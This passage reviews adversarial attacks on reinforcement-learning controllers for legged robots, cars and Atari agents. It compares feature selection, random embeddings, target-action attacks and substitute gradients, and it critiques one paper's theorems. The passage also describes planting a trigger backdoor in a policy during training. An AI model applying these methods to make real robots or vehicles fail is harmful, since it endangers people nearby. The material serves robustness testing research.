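STAR adds a second goal to reducing the victim's return. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. The attacker tries to increase the information that its perturbation η shares with the state s and, within each state, with the victim's action a, while reducing the uncertainty about that action. These aims combine into one quantity to maximize:

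H(η) − H(η | s, a) − H(a | s)

The researchers treat H(η) as fixed, which leaves two entropies to minimize. Minimizing them favors attacks that use a predictable perturbation in each situation and make the victim's action predictable too. The entropy terms have a weight of only 0.0002 in the experiments.

The stated purpose is to push the victim into a wider range of states, where it may be more vulnerable, but neither of the remaining terms measures which states the victim visits. A robot that always does the same thing in each state could easily visit fewer states. The printed training rule also has the opposite sign from the objective, so minimizing it would make the perturbations and actions less predictable.

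The objective doesn't score individual features either, so it can't by itself identify which ones to favor. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to score them in an attack on teams of agents in StarCraft II. For each number that an agent observes, the attack calculates how much information it carries about the teammates' actions, then sets only the highest-scoring numbers to zero. In a test on one agent with seven teammates, it hid 35 numbers, which matched the ones that describe those teammates. The attack does select features, but replacing a reading with zero can be a much larger change than a small ε would allow.

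### Better evidence, but still no test of the mask

STAR's experiments used 20 episodes per setting on two four-legged robots, the ANYmal and the Aliengo. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Best baseline | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.674 ± 0.084 | 0.622 ± 0.079 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 0.782 ± 0.041 | 0.714 ± 0.061 |

STAR's lead is about 2.0 standard errors on the Aliengo and 4.1 on the ANYmal, which makes it more convincing than AGMR's. The published percentages for the ANYmal are too high because they are its drop in reward divided by the Aliengo's unattacked reward. Dividing by the ANYmal's own unattacked reward lowers STAR's reduction from 45.4% to 37.4% and the best baseline's from 38.2% to 31.5%, which doesn't change the ranking.

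STAR also caused the most falls, measured as a share of all control steps. For the ANYmal, the rate rose from 0.025% (one fall in 4,000 steps) to 0.746% (one in 134). The Aliengo fell once every 70 steps under STAR, but it already fell about once every 216 steps without an attack, which makes it a poor test of how well an attack finds hidden weaknesses.

A heat map of the perturbations over 200 steps shows STAR concentrating its changes on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a pattern that repeats roughly in time with the robot's stride. The strongest baseline spreads its changes more evenly. The pattern suggests that the network learned something about walking rather than settling on a fixed list of features, but the heat map doesn't show that this pattern caused the extra damage. STAR's ablation, like AGMR's, varies only ε, so the contributions of the mask and the information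 objective remain unknown.

Retraining against STAR gave results similar to AGMR's. The Aliengo's median reward then stayed above 0.83 under every attack tested, compared with 0.65 to 0.8 for the original policy. The ANYmal's stayed above 1.0.

### Do STAR's theorems justify concentrating perturbations?

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems in support of STAR's design. The first gives a condition that they say every successful attack must meet, and they take it to mean that perturbations should be small and well targeted. The second gives a condition that they say guarantees success, and they conclude from it that an attack should make the victim visit a wider range of states.

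Both conditions depend on a quantity δ (here not a perturbation), which is meant to measure how much the attack changes the victim's choices. For each state, δ adds up the changes in probability over all possible actions. This sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the attack. For example, if an attack changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

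With δ = 0, the first condition becomes

0 ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × D

where D is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, 0.5 in this example. D is never negative, so every attack meets the condition, including useless ones. The second condition becomes 0 ≥ c × D, where c is positive whenever its assumptions hold. Only an attack that changes none of the victim's action probabilities can meet it, and such an attack does no damage.

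Neither condition involves individual features, so even a corrected version of δ wouldn't show that an attacker should favor some features over others. The evidence for concentrating perturbations in STAR therefore comes from its experiments.

### Choosing the moment instead of the feature

The mask can also change the strength of the whole attack from one step to the next. All features move by 0.75ε if STAR's network favors every one of them, and by 0.25ε if it favors none. The attack could therefore be more effective by making its larger changes at vulnerable moments, such as when a foot lands, even if it treated all features alike. The repeating pattern in the heat map would also fit that explanation.

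Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied timing more directly in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, an earlier version of *Keep on Going*. They trained an attacker that was penalized for every step at which it interfered. The attacker left a simulated humanoid alone on flat ground, then made it fall with a few perturbations as the robot approached stairs. An attacker that interfered at every step was stronger overall, as expected from the subset argument for an attacker that faces no penalty. The selective attacker was more useful for retraining, because policies trained against it lost less of their normal performance.

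*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks simulated self-driving cars by choosing both when to interfere and which input to change. The policy receives a camera image and a list of numbers for the car's speed and planned route. At each step, the attacker can replace one of these two inputs with its value from ten steps earlier, up to 30 times in a 50-step episode. One policy collided in 35.6% of episodes under this attack, compared with 6.8% without an attack. Delaying a random input at random times gave a collision rate of 4.0%, and delaying both inputs at random times gave 12.0%.

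These comparisons don't separate the effect of choosing which input to delay from the effect of choosing when to delay it, but another of their tests partly does. It used a policy built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and the attacker could delay only the camera image. Learned timing still raised the collision rate to 62%, compared with at most 2% when the delays came at random times.

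## Cutting the cost of search without choosing features

Feature selection misses every failure that depends on a feature it leaves out. Attackers can also reduce the search effort without leaving out any features. They can tie the features to a few random coordinates, search over the policy's actions instead of its observations, or take gradients from a substitute for the victim policy.

### Random embeddings

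Hutter and colleagues call their method REMBO, for random embedding Bayesian optimization. The attacker draws a matrix A of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with one row for each of the D features and one column for each of d coordinates. The search then chooses a short vector y, and the matrix turns it into a full perturbation:

δ = Ay, so the search minimizes g(y) = m(Ay)

where m is the safety margin. For the Humanoid's 47 features and nine coordinates, A has 423 entries, which stay fixed during the search. The Gaussian process has only nine inputs, which avoids much of the difficulty of modeling 47.

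The method relies on a low effective dimension. A function has effective dimension dₑ if it varies along only dₑ directions and stays constant along every direction perpendicular to them. These directions can mix many features. In the earlier 40-feature example, failure depends on a single weighted sum, so the effective dimension is 1 even though all 40 features have some effect. Hutter and colleagues prove that if d is at least dₑ and the perturbation is unbounded, then for any perturbation there is almost certainly a y that gives the same result.

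Suppose an attacker can change three features, tilt, height and knee angle, each by between −1 and 1 in units of ε. Suppose also that the harm to the robot is the change in tilt minus the change in height, and the knee angle has no effect. With one coordinate y and A = (0.5, −1.5, 0.8), the three changes are 0.5y, −1.5y and 0.8y. Without the limits, the harm would be 0.5y + 1.5y = 2y, so the attacker could reach any level of harm by varying y alone.

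### How the limits distort the mapping

REMBO clips any feature that would exceed its limit:

| y | Tilt, height and knee before clipping | After clipping | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25, −0.75, 0.4 | 0.25, −0.75, 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5, −1.5, 0.8 | 0.5, −1, 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, −3, 1.6 | 1, −1, 1 | 2.0 |

Height reaches its limit at y = 0.67, and beyond that the harm grows only a quarter as fast. REMBO normally searches each coordinate between −√d and √d, here −1 to 1, so it would miss the strongest attack at y = 2.

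With a less lucky matrix, A = (0.5, 1.5, 0.8), tilt and height always move in the same direction, so their effects partly cancel. The greatest harm is 0.67, a third of the maximum, and searching a wider range of y would not increase it.

In the 40-feature example, following one random direction until every feature hits a limit changes the weighted sum by about 2.3ε on average, compared with 11.2ε for the best attack. An attacker with nine coordinates does much better and can usually push all eight strong features to their harmful limits at once, because eight equations in nine unknowns generally have a solution. When each feature has its own limit, the number of coordinates an attacker needs therefore depends on how many features matter as well as on the effective dimension.

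*Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Letham, Calandra and colleagues, 2020) shows that with more than two coordinates, nearly every point in REMBO's search region requires clipping. With nine coordinates, a typical point would put about 85% of the Humanoid's features at their limits. The score changes at a different rate each time another feature reaches its limit, so a standard Gaussian process fits it poorly. Clipping isn't necessarily bad for the attack itself, since the strongest L∞ attacks are often at the limits.

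Their own method, ALEBO, uses a model suited to mixed features and considers only values of y that need no clipping, so it can reach fewer perturbations. For 100 inputs of which six matter, the probability that the best point is reachable is near zero with six coordinates, about 50% with 12 and nearly 100% with 20. These figures assume that the best point is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed range, and a point with all six inputs at their limits would be harder to reach. For the Humanoid, 20 coordinates would be less than half of 47 but more than twice the nine features that Xiong and colleagues kept.

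Another variant, HeSBO, avoids clipping by making each feature a copy of one coordinate, with a random sign. Two important features may share a coordinate and have the wrong signs. Letham and colleagues calculate only a 22% chance that the best point is reachable with six important features and 12 coordinates.

### Do random embeddings find better points?

REMBO works well on functions built to suit it. Hutter and colleagues tested a function of 25 inputs in which only two mattered. Standard Bayesian optimization did no better than random search, while REMBO did well, and it did just as well with a billion inputs. With two coordinates and a single matrix, however, REMBO's search region missed the best point in 13 of 50 runs. Dividing the 500 trials among four independent matrices would reduce the chance that all four miss it to 0.26⁴, or about 0.5%.

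The same experiments include an almost direct comparison with feature selection. A method by Chen, Castro and Krause first identifies the relevant inputs and then searches only those. It performed best when two separate inputs mattered, but worst when the researchers rotated the function so that its value depended on two mixtures of the inputs. The rotation did not affect REMBO. An attacker might therefore prefer selection if a few individual readings cause falls, and an embedding if falls depend on a few combinations of many readings.

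On real problems the results are weaker. Standard Bayesian optimization beat REMBO on a body-tracking classifier with 14 settings, all of which seemed to matter. Letham and colleagues tuned 72 settings of a walking controller for a simulated six-legged robot. REMBO was only slightly better than random search and ALEBO was clearly better, but CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples a cloud of candidates and shifts it toward the best ones, beat every Bayesian method. Letham and colleagues suspect this is because a small change in settings makes the robot suddenly fall in some regions and hardly matters in others. They were looking for a good walk, but a search for falls would face the same discontinuities.

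Well-tuned Bayesian optimization and linear models can often search all the inputs directly, at least with hundreds of trials, so an embedding may no longer be necessary. *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models* (2026) reports that on problems with more than 50 inputs, CMA-ES needs about as many trials as TuRBO, a leading local form of Bayesian optimization.

Doumont and colleagues prove that with common acquisition functions, including expected improvement, trials chosen using an ordinary linear model always have at least one input at its limit. This hurt performance on their benchmarks, so they mapped the inputs onto a sphere to prevent it. But if a robot's safety margin is nearly linear within a small ε, the best L∞ attack is at the limits, so this tendency could help an attacker and the correction may be unnecessary.

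### The braking car

Ghosh and colleagues used a random embedding in only one of their controller tests, in which a car brakes for an obstacle based on 100 sensor readings, one per step. The car starts 5 meters from the obstacle, moving at 3 meters per second, and the attack can set each reading of the obstacle's position anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 meters.

With the same 250 trials, searching the embedding found more failures on average than random testing but fewer than searching all 100 readings. Compressing the readings more made the embedded search perform worse. In the worst failure from each of ten repetitions, the car overshot the obstacle by an average of 1.4 centimeters with the full search and 0.7 centimeters with random testing.

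The car's controller is linear, so until the car's acceleration reaches a limit, its position at any moment depends on a weighted sum of the past readings. This suggests a low effective dimension, but the strongest attack has to push many readings in the same direction, making the obstacle look farther away for as long as possible. A single random coordinate pushes about half of the readings each way, so much of the effect cancels. If all 100 readings had equal weight, the net effect would average about 8% of the maximum. More coordinates would reduce the cancellation, which fits the finding that heavier compression did more damage.

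Ghosh and colleagues therefore never tested the embedding on a learned controller. They did attack two tasks with learned controllers, but these had few enough inputs to search directly. The car on a hill had five. The other task, in which a robot had to reach a target, had six, two each for the target's position, the robot's position and its velocity. On the robot task, random testing found no failures in three of ten repetitions, while the guided search with separate models found some in all ten.

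### Choosing the action first

A false reading can harm a robot only by changing its action, and robots usually have fewer motors than readings. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, use this to shrink the search without leaving out any readings. Their attack, PA-AD, has two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the current state and chooses a target action â. An "actor" then finds the false observation within the budget that brings the victim's action closest to the target:

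õ = argmin ‖π(õ) − â‖, subject to ‖õ − o‖∞ ≤ ε

The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so the director learns which wrong actions do the most damage over the whole run. The actor needs no training but requires access to the victim's gradients.

Having the director choose a target action loses nothing in principle if the policy always gives the same action for the same reading. Any false observation leads to some action a. If the director chooses a as its target, an exact actor will find an observation that produces a, and the robot will move in the same way. In practice, the actor takes only one sign-gradient step of size ε. Suppose a torque equals twice the tilt reading plus the height reading, and ε is 0.1. That step changes the torque by 0.3 even if the director's target requires a change of only 0.1. The actor can also miss the target when the readings affect a robot's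 several torques differently.

Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with SA-RL, an earlier attack that trains a network to output a change to every reading. The table shows mean rewards over 50 episodes. The torque counts are those of the standard simulated robots.

| Robot | Readings | Torques | ε | No attack | Random | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 160 |
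| Walker | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD was stronger on three of the four robots, and its lead was largest on the Ant, where the search shrinks from 111 numbers to eight. For the PyBullet Humanoid, the search would shrink from 44 numbers to 17.

PA-AD uses the victim's gradients and SA-RL does not, so the gradients, as well as the smaller search, could explain PA-AD's lead. On the Ant, PA-AD already did considerable damage at the start of training, before the director had learned anything useful. But gradients alone don't explain the result, because an attack that used them only to change the current action as much as possible left the Ant with a reward of 1,759. Giving SA-RL the same gradients would help separate the two effects.

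PA-AD was also easier to tune. Sun and colleagues tried 216 training settings for each attack on the Walker. Most SA-RL attackers left the reward between 4,000 and 4,500, barely below normal. Only one brought it below 2,000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD attackers. An engineer who tried a few SA-RL settings could easily conclude that the Walker was robust.

The results were similar for policies trained to resist attack. An Ant policy trained against SA-RL still earned a reward of 3,765 under SA-RL, but only 220 under PA-AD with the same ε.

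Training one PA-AD attacker took 2 million steps, or 5 million for the Ant. Xiong and colleagues' state-by-state search of one Humanoid walk takes up to 40 million steps, from 40,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps each. A trained PA-AD attacker also works in new states without further trials. However, the reported results come from the best of 50 attackers, and training all 50 for 2 million steps each would take 100 million steps.

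### Borrowed gradients

If the attacker can't read the victim's gradients, a substitute policy may have similar ones. Fan and colleagues use their 20 recorded episodes and copy of the task to train three models:

1. A **constraint score** ĉ learns to give −1 to states in the recordings and +1 to states visited by the attacker's own policy. It never sees the real safety rule.
2. A **substitute policy** π̂ practices the task while trying to avoid states with high scores. It and the constraint score improve in turn, over two rounds of 20 episodes.
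3. A **dynamics model** f learns from the recordings to predict the next observation after an action.

At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the change to the readings that maximizes

ĉ(f(oₜ, π̂(oₜ + δ)))

The substitute receives the false readings, but the dynamics model receives the true ones, because the attack doesn't move the robot's body. The attacker takes 25 sign-gradient steps of 0.05ε, each of which can change every reading. The attacker sends the victim only the final result, so the search requires no trials on the victim.

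Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated driving and drone tasks, with three budgets for each. Without an attack, the mean safety cost per episode was at most 1.14. At the largest budget shown, it was between 11.93 and 256.62, depending on the task. The attack beat random perturbations in 12 of the 15 tests, and in seven of those it also beat attacks that used the victim's own critics. It did worse than random perturbations in the other three tests, which were at the smallest budget in one driving task and the two smaller budgets in one drone task.

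The recordings can come from a different policy for the same task. The median attack cost was then 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. Keeping a controller's logs secret therefore offers little protection if recordings of another safe controller are available.

A sign-gradient attack needs only the direction of each slope. If all the readings have equal influence and the substitute gets 70% of the directions right, the 30% that are wrong cancel an equal number of correct ones, and the attack keeps 40% of its strength. Random directions are right half the time, so their effects cancel on average.

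The experiments on a small wheeled robot measured how much the attack weakens when it uses a substitute's gradients instead of the victim's. At ε = 0.1, its mean safety cost was 81.9% with the victim's gradients and 65.2% with the substitute's, a difference that could be due to chance given the small number of runs. The mean safety cost of an attack that only tried to change the action as much as possible fell from 83.9% to 34.7%. Aiming at predicted unsafe states seems to make up for some of the error in the substitute's gradients.

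Borrowed gradients can also make a victim look safer than it is. Fan and colleagues attacked a car policy that had been trained with a penalty for changing its actions sharply when its readings changed slightly. With borrowed gradients, its safety cost was only 0.8, compared with 96.8 for the ordinary policy. When the attack used the penalized policy's own gradients, its safety cost was 7.5.

### Comparing the methods

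| Method | Access | Trials | Perturbations it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage feature selection | Runs from perturbed states | 40 per state in each stage | Any change to the selected features |
| REMBO | Runs with chosen perturbations | 250 to 500 per search in the tests above | Changes to all features, in combinations set by the matrix |
| PA-AD | The victim's gradients and rewards | 2 to 5 million steps per attacker | Changes to all features, aimed at a target action |
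| Substitute model | 20 recorded episodes and a copy of the task | 40 practice episodes, none on the victim | Changes to all features, in directions set by the substitute |

An attack that changes every feature can still miss some failures. REMBO can change all 47 of the Humanoid's features, but it can't lower the torso while tipping it forward if its matrix only lowers the torso when it also tips it backward. An attack on nine selected features could easily make both changes if both features were among the nine. The attacker can draw a new matrix when REMBO fails, but each one requires a new search.

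PA-AD and the substitute model also work only for false readings, so neither can replace Xiong and colleagues' search, which shifts the robot's body. An attacker could instead try gradients from a learned dynamics model, but Fan and colleagues' model predicts only one step.

REMBO applies to body shifts. To compare it with feature selection on equal numbers of inputs, one could run the same 40-trial search on nine random coordinates and on the forest's nine features. REMBO would also avoid the 40 trials per state that feature selection first uses to rank the features.

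## How attack success varies with the share of features kept

An attacker who selects features must keep enough of them to make the robot fall, but few enough to search with the available trials. Few studies have varied the number of features while holding the rest of the attack fixed, and their curves of attack success against number of features differ in shape.

### The Humanoid at 20%

Xiong and colleagues' guided attack made 2.00% of runs unsafe when it targeted the top 20% of the Humanoid's features (nine of 47), compared with 0.38% for random perturbations. The rate was 5.3 times as high, but the difference combines the effects of guidance and feature selection.

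The researchers don't report reducing the features for the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, so these robots give a rough idea of what guidance achieves by itself. Across their 14 policies, guidance multiplied the failure rate by a median of 7.3. The figure for the Humanoid is lower, at 5.3, so it isn't evidence that selection helped. But the Humanoid has more features than the other robots, and guidance might have raised its failure rate even less without selection.

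The graph of the guided attack's success rate at several shares of features kept isolates the effect of selection. The text gives only one of its values, 2.00% for the top 20%. The graph covers only one robot, one policy and one ε, so its shape may differ for others. If the researchers chose 20% because it did best in this graph, the 2.00% is probably a little too high, since the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

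The attack on all 47 features serves as a baseline, but the attacker also has to run it to rank the features. Selection is worthwhile if, after that ranking, the next 40 runs per state find more failures on nine features than on all 47. Comparing 40 runs on nine features with the 40 runs on all 47 doesn't test this.

### One feature, half of them or all

Li and colleagues' attack, TooBadRL, tampers with the victim's training to plant a backdoor. The attacker sometimes sets certain features to fixed values, called the trigger, and rewards the policy for responding with a chosen action. In four simulated tasks, Li and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value and compared putting the trigger in the top feature, the top half and all of them.

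The success rate is the share of trigger appearances in which the policy takes the chosen action. Normal performance is the policy's reward without the trigger, on a scale where 1 is the best observed.

| Task | Success: one | Success: half | Success: all | Normal: one | Normal: half | Normal: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.929 |
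| Pendulum | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| Hopper | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

Keeping all the features instead of one raised the success rate in three tasks and lowered it slightly in Acrobot. Li and colleagues still favor a single feature because their score combines attack success with the policy's normal performance. That makes sense for a backdoor, since a policy that walks badly may arouse suspicion before anyone uses the trigger. An attack on a finished policy can't change the policy's normal performance, so only the success rate matters.

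The success rates in those columns barely change with the number of features kept, which is unsurprising when training has taught the policy to respond to the trigger. The small differences may be noise. Li and colleagues report what appears to be the same single-feature attack elsewhere in the study, averaged over ten random seeds instead of five. Its success rates there differ from these by 0.015 to 0.051, depending on the task, and in every task that gap exceeds the largest difference between feature counts.

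### A few pixels are enough in Atari games

An older experiment found a much steeper curve. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed between one and ten pixels of the screen in six Atari games. Ten pixels are 0.14% of the 84 × 84 screen. They attacked policies trained with four algorithms, and the attacker could see only the probabilities each policy gave to its actions.

The attacker used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a group of candidates, then recombines and randomly alters them. Each candidate listed the position and new value of every pixel to change. The search stopped when the policy's top-ranked action changed, or after 400 queries. In the tests that varied the number of pixels, the attacker targeted only frames in which the policy's confidence in its action was above average.

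The damage generally grew with the number of pixels attacked, and in most games four or fewer were enough to ruin the policy almost completely. In Breakout, attacking a single pixel cut the reward of all four policies by more than half. In Qbert, attacking two pixels reduced one policy's score from 10,000 to 0.

The curve rose even though the search became harder. An attacker changing ten pixels has to choose 30 numbers, compared with three for one pixel, and the limit stayed at 400 queries. But each query takes only one pass through the policy, while each of the Humanoid attacker's 40 trials is a run of up to 1,000 steps. Qu and colleagues also found that the search was much faster when it started from the pixels that had worked in the previous attacked frame. Sometimes those pixels worked again without further search.

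This experiment limits the number of pixels changed but not the size of each change, so a pixel can go from black to white. The attacker also chooses new pixels in every frame, whereas feature selection fixes the list in advance. Changing a fixed set of four pixels would probably do less damage. The curve ends at 0.14% of the screen, so it can't show whether attacking 20% of the pixels would work better than attacking all of them.

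### Camera images in 2025 and 2026

Two newer studies of attacks on camera images do include a test that perturbs the full image. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. It perturbs either the whole image or only the roughly 10% of patches with the highest attention weights, which measure how strongly the model's vision component draws on each patch. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the arm failed. Without an attack, it failed 23.5%.

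| ε | Random noise | Top 10% of patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.3% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 25.2% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure is based on 2,000 attempts, so the small differences between the last two columns could easily be chance. Dropping 90% of the patches saves no trials because the attacker can read the vision component's gradients. The flat curve suggests that those patches add little to the attack's strength.

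According to the published algorithm, the search starts from random noise over the whole image, and the selection restricts only the later updates. The other patches may still contain noise, although noise alone hardly increased failures. The experiment also has no control with a random 10% of patches, so it is unclear whether the attention weights identified the right patches or any tenth of the image would have worked as well.

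Wang and colleagues included such a control in their attack on a simulated walking robot. They selected patterns of changes across the whole image rather than individual pixels. They first ran 600 gradient attacks that lowered the critic's predicted return, then kept the 32 patterns that best summarized the resulting perturbations. A full search can change all 12,288 numbers in the image. Some versions of the attack smooth the perturbation over time, so only rows with the same smoothing can be compared fairly.

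| Directions searched | Smoothing | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen | Yes | 26.07% |
| 32 random | Yes | 6.90% |
| 32 chosen | No | 26.84% |
| All 12,288 | No | 12.61% |

Attacks along the chosen directions did almost four times as much damage as attacks along the same number of random ones, so the choice of directions was important. Reducing the search from 12,288 directions to 32 also more than doubled the damage. Every perturbation available to the smaller search was also available to the full search, so the full search must have missed better attacks.

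The full search lowers the critic's prediction separately for each frame, so its perturbations can change from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory of earlier frames dilutes changing perturbations, while a small set of shared directions keeps them consistent. Too few trials probably doesn't explain the difference between the searches, because both used gradients and took eight steps per frame. The results are averages over only five episodes, with no measure of spread, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

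An attack limited to a badly chosen subset can be less effective than a full search. When Wang and colleagues based both the directions and the attack on predicted immediate reward instead of predicted return, the robot lost only 4.84% of its reward, which is less than it lost under the full search and no more than it lost with random directions.

Attacks limited to random directions are weak because those directions capture little of the slope. With 32 random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions, the steepest slope is typically √(32/12,288), or about 5%, of the steepest slope overall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) proves a similar result for a simple policy with a few sensitive directions. A random perturbation is almost perpendicular to all of them, so it rarely affects the reward. Random subsets of features behave differently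 under an L∞ limit, because any influential feature in the subset can still change by the full ε.

### Why the curve rises, peaks or flattens

The earlier example of a robot with eight strong features and 32 weak ones can produce all of these shapes under an L∞ limit. Suppose that example's simple guided attacker, which measures each kept feature before pushing them all at once, already ranks the features perfectly. The table shows the share of runs that fail for a fragile robot, which falls when the weighted sum exceeds 4ε, and for a sturdy one, which falls above 10ε.

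| Share kept | Fragile, 40 runs | Fragile, 400 runs | Sturdy, 40 runs | Sturdy, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 78% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 48% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 23% | 92% | 23% | 92% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

With 40 runs, success on the fragile robot is highest at the 20% share, then drops because measuring the weak features uses up the runs. With 400 runs, measurement takes only a small part of the total, and the curve is almost flat from 20% onward. The sturdy robot doesn't fall until the attacker adds many weak features to the strong ones, so its curve stays at zero up to a larger share. A share that works well on one robot can therefore fail completely on another, even when their features have the same weights.

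A white-box attacker, who can compute the policy's gradients, could skip the measurement runs. Every run would then succeed once the kept features were strong enough, so the curve would rise to 100% and stay there. This would explain ADVLA's flat results if 10% of the patches were already enough. But access to gradients doesn't guarantee this shape. Wang and colleagues' full search had gradients and still did worse than the smaller one, and Gross and colleagues found that a gradient attack on every feature sometimes failed where an attack on one feature succeeded.

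*Learning to Attack* (2026) reports that input dimension strongly affects an attack that searches using a Gaussian process. The victim is a bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. With the raw input, the attack needed ten times as many samples as with a few computed features, yet it caused only about half as much regret, the payoff lost through bad choices (287 with the raw input, 573 with the computed features). The computed features are summaries such as the victim's uncertainty, not a subset of the raw inputs, so the gain may come partly from better information rather than from a smaller search space.

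Under an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each feature separately, a gradient attack gains little by changing any feature less than the limit allows. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes a one-step gradient attack on an electricity-grid controller that pushed more than 92% of the perturbed voltage readings to the limit. An L2 limit caps the combined change across all features, so keeping features with little influence on the policy barely strengthens the best attack and makes random perturbations much less effective. This may be why the evenly spread attack on the wheeled robot failed in Zhang and colleagues' STAR study.

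The success rates in the table are percentages of all runs, following Xiong and colleagues. Counting the states with at least one failure instead would change the first column to 100% at every share of features kept from 20% to 75%, because even a slow search succeeds eventually. Reward and failures can also rank attacks differently. In the voltage study, the one-step attack cut the mean reward more, but an attack with many small steps caused substantially more voltage violations.

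### An experiment that could separate the causes

For the Humanoid, an experimenter could compare attacks on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the features, or five, nine, 24 and 47 features. At each share below 100%, one attack would use the highest-ranked features and another would use a random set of the same size. The experimenter would run both a guided search and purely random trials on each set, for a total of 14 combinations. All of them would use the same ε, starting states and definition of a fall.

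Each attack should also get the same total number of trials, say 80 per state on average. Attacks on selected features would use half of these for ranking and half on the test states. Attacks on random sets, or on all 47 features, need no ranking and could use all 80 on the test states. The ranking should come from walks separate from the test walks. Otherwise, it could favor features that happened to matter in the test states, and the attack would look better than it would on a new walk.

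Every test state should get a new random set of features, because a single set could be unusually good or bad. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly chooses at random which agents in a team to attack, so that a convenient choice can't exaggerate the damage.

Comparing the best-ranked features with random sets is most informative when the attack keeps only a small share of features. In 40 runs on the fragile robot, attacking the best eight features succeeds 78% of the time. Only 3.7% of random sets of eight are strong enough to make the robot fall at all, so their average success rate is about 3%. When the attack keeps half the features, the success rates are much closer, at 48% for the best features and 42% for random sets, because most random halves include enough strong features. Researchers who tested only the 50% share could wrongly conclude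 that ranking is useless.

A fair comparison across shares also has to use the same search settings throughout or give every share the same amount of tuning. In an ablation of *SEBA*, a change to how the attacker's critic was trained raised a simulated walker's reward under attack from 35.74 to 118.11, even though the attack could alter the same features. Retuning the search only for the 20% attack, and not for the full one, could create a similar difference.

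Because runs from the same state are correlated, the sample size should be the number of states, preferably from separate walks. About 350 states per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference if the share of states with at least one failure rose from 30% to 40%. The full experiment would then need 14 × 350 × 80 = 392,000 runs, slightly fewer than Xiong and colleagues' search would use on ten full walks.

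The possible results have fairly distinct explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Selected features beat random sets of the same size | The ranking found influential features |
| Random sets beat all 47 features, but only with guided search | The search works better with fewer features |
| Guided search does best with all 47 features | The weaker features add needed strength |
| Selected features beat all 47 even with random trials | Some of the dropped features tend to prevent falls when perturbed |

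Repeating the guided searches with 400 trials per state would show whether attack success peaks at a small share of features because the searches have too few trials. If so, the curve should flatten or the peak should move toward 100%. If the peak does not move, the search probably has some other weakness, as Wang and colleagues' full-image search seems to. Testing a second policy and a few other values of ε would then show whether keeping 20% of features is a useful rule or only suited one Humanoid policy.

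## Attack strength against coverage of failures

The success rates compared so far count every failed run equally, so an attack that makes a robot fall the same way 40 times scores as well as one that finds 40 different falls. That suits an attacker who needs only one reliable way to cause a crash, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy also cares about coverage, the share of possible failures that a search can reach. Keeping only the influential features may produce more failures per trial, but the search cannot find a failure that depends on changing a feature that was left out.

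A search can lose variety even without dropping features. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that steers a simulated car, using a different road for each test. One search made small changes to roads on which the policy had failed during training. On average, 36.8 of its 50 tests ended in failure, but 33.0 of these exactly repeated known failures, and the other 3.8 fell into only 1.1 groups of similar crashes. Another search used the same learned model to score 3,000 new roads and ran the 50 that seemed most likely to cause a failure. Far fewer of its tests ended in failure, but it found on average 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups.

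### A failure that needs two features

Suppose a robot falls when the product of two perturbations, x and y, exceeds 0.8, and each can range from −1 to 1 in units of ε. The failures lie in two small corners, where both perturbations are strongly positive or both are strongly negative. If an attacker draws x and y at random, the product of their sizes exceeds 0.8 with probability 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 ln 0.8, or about 2.1%. They have the same sign half the time, so the failure rate is about 1.1%.

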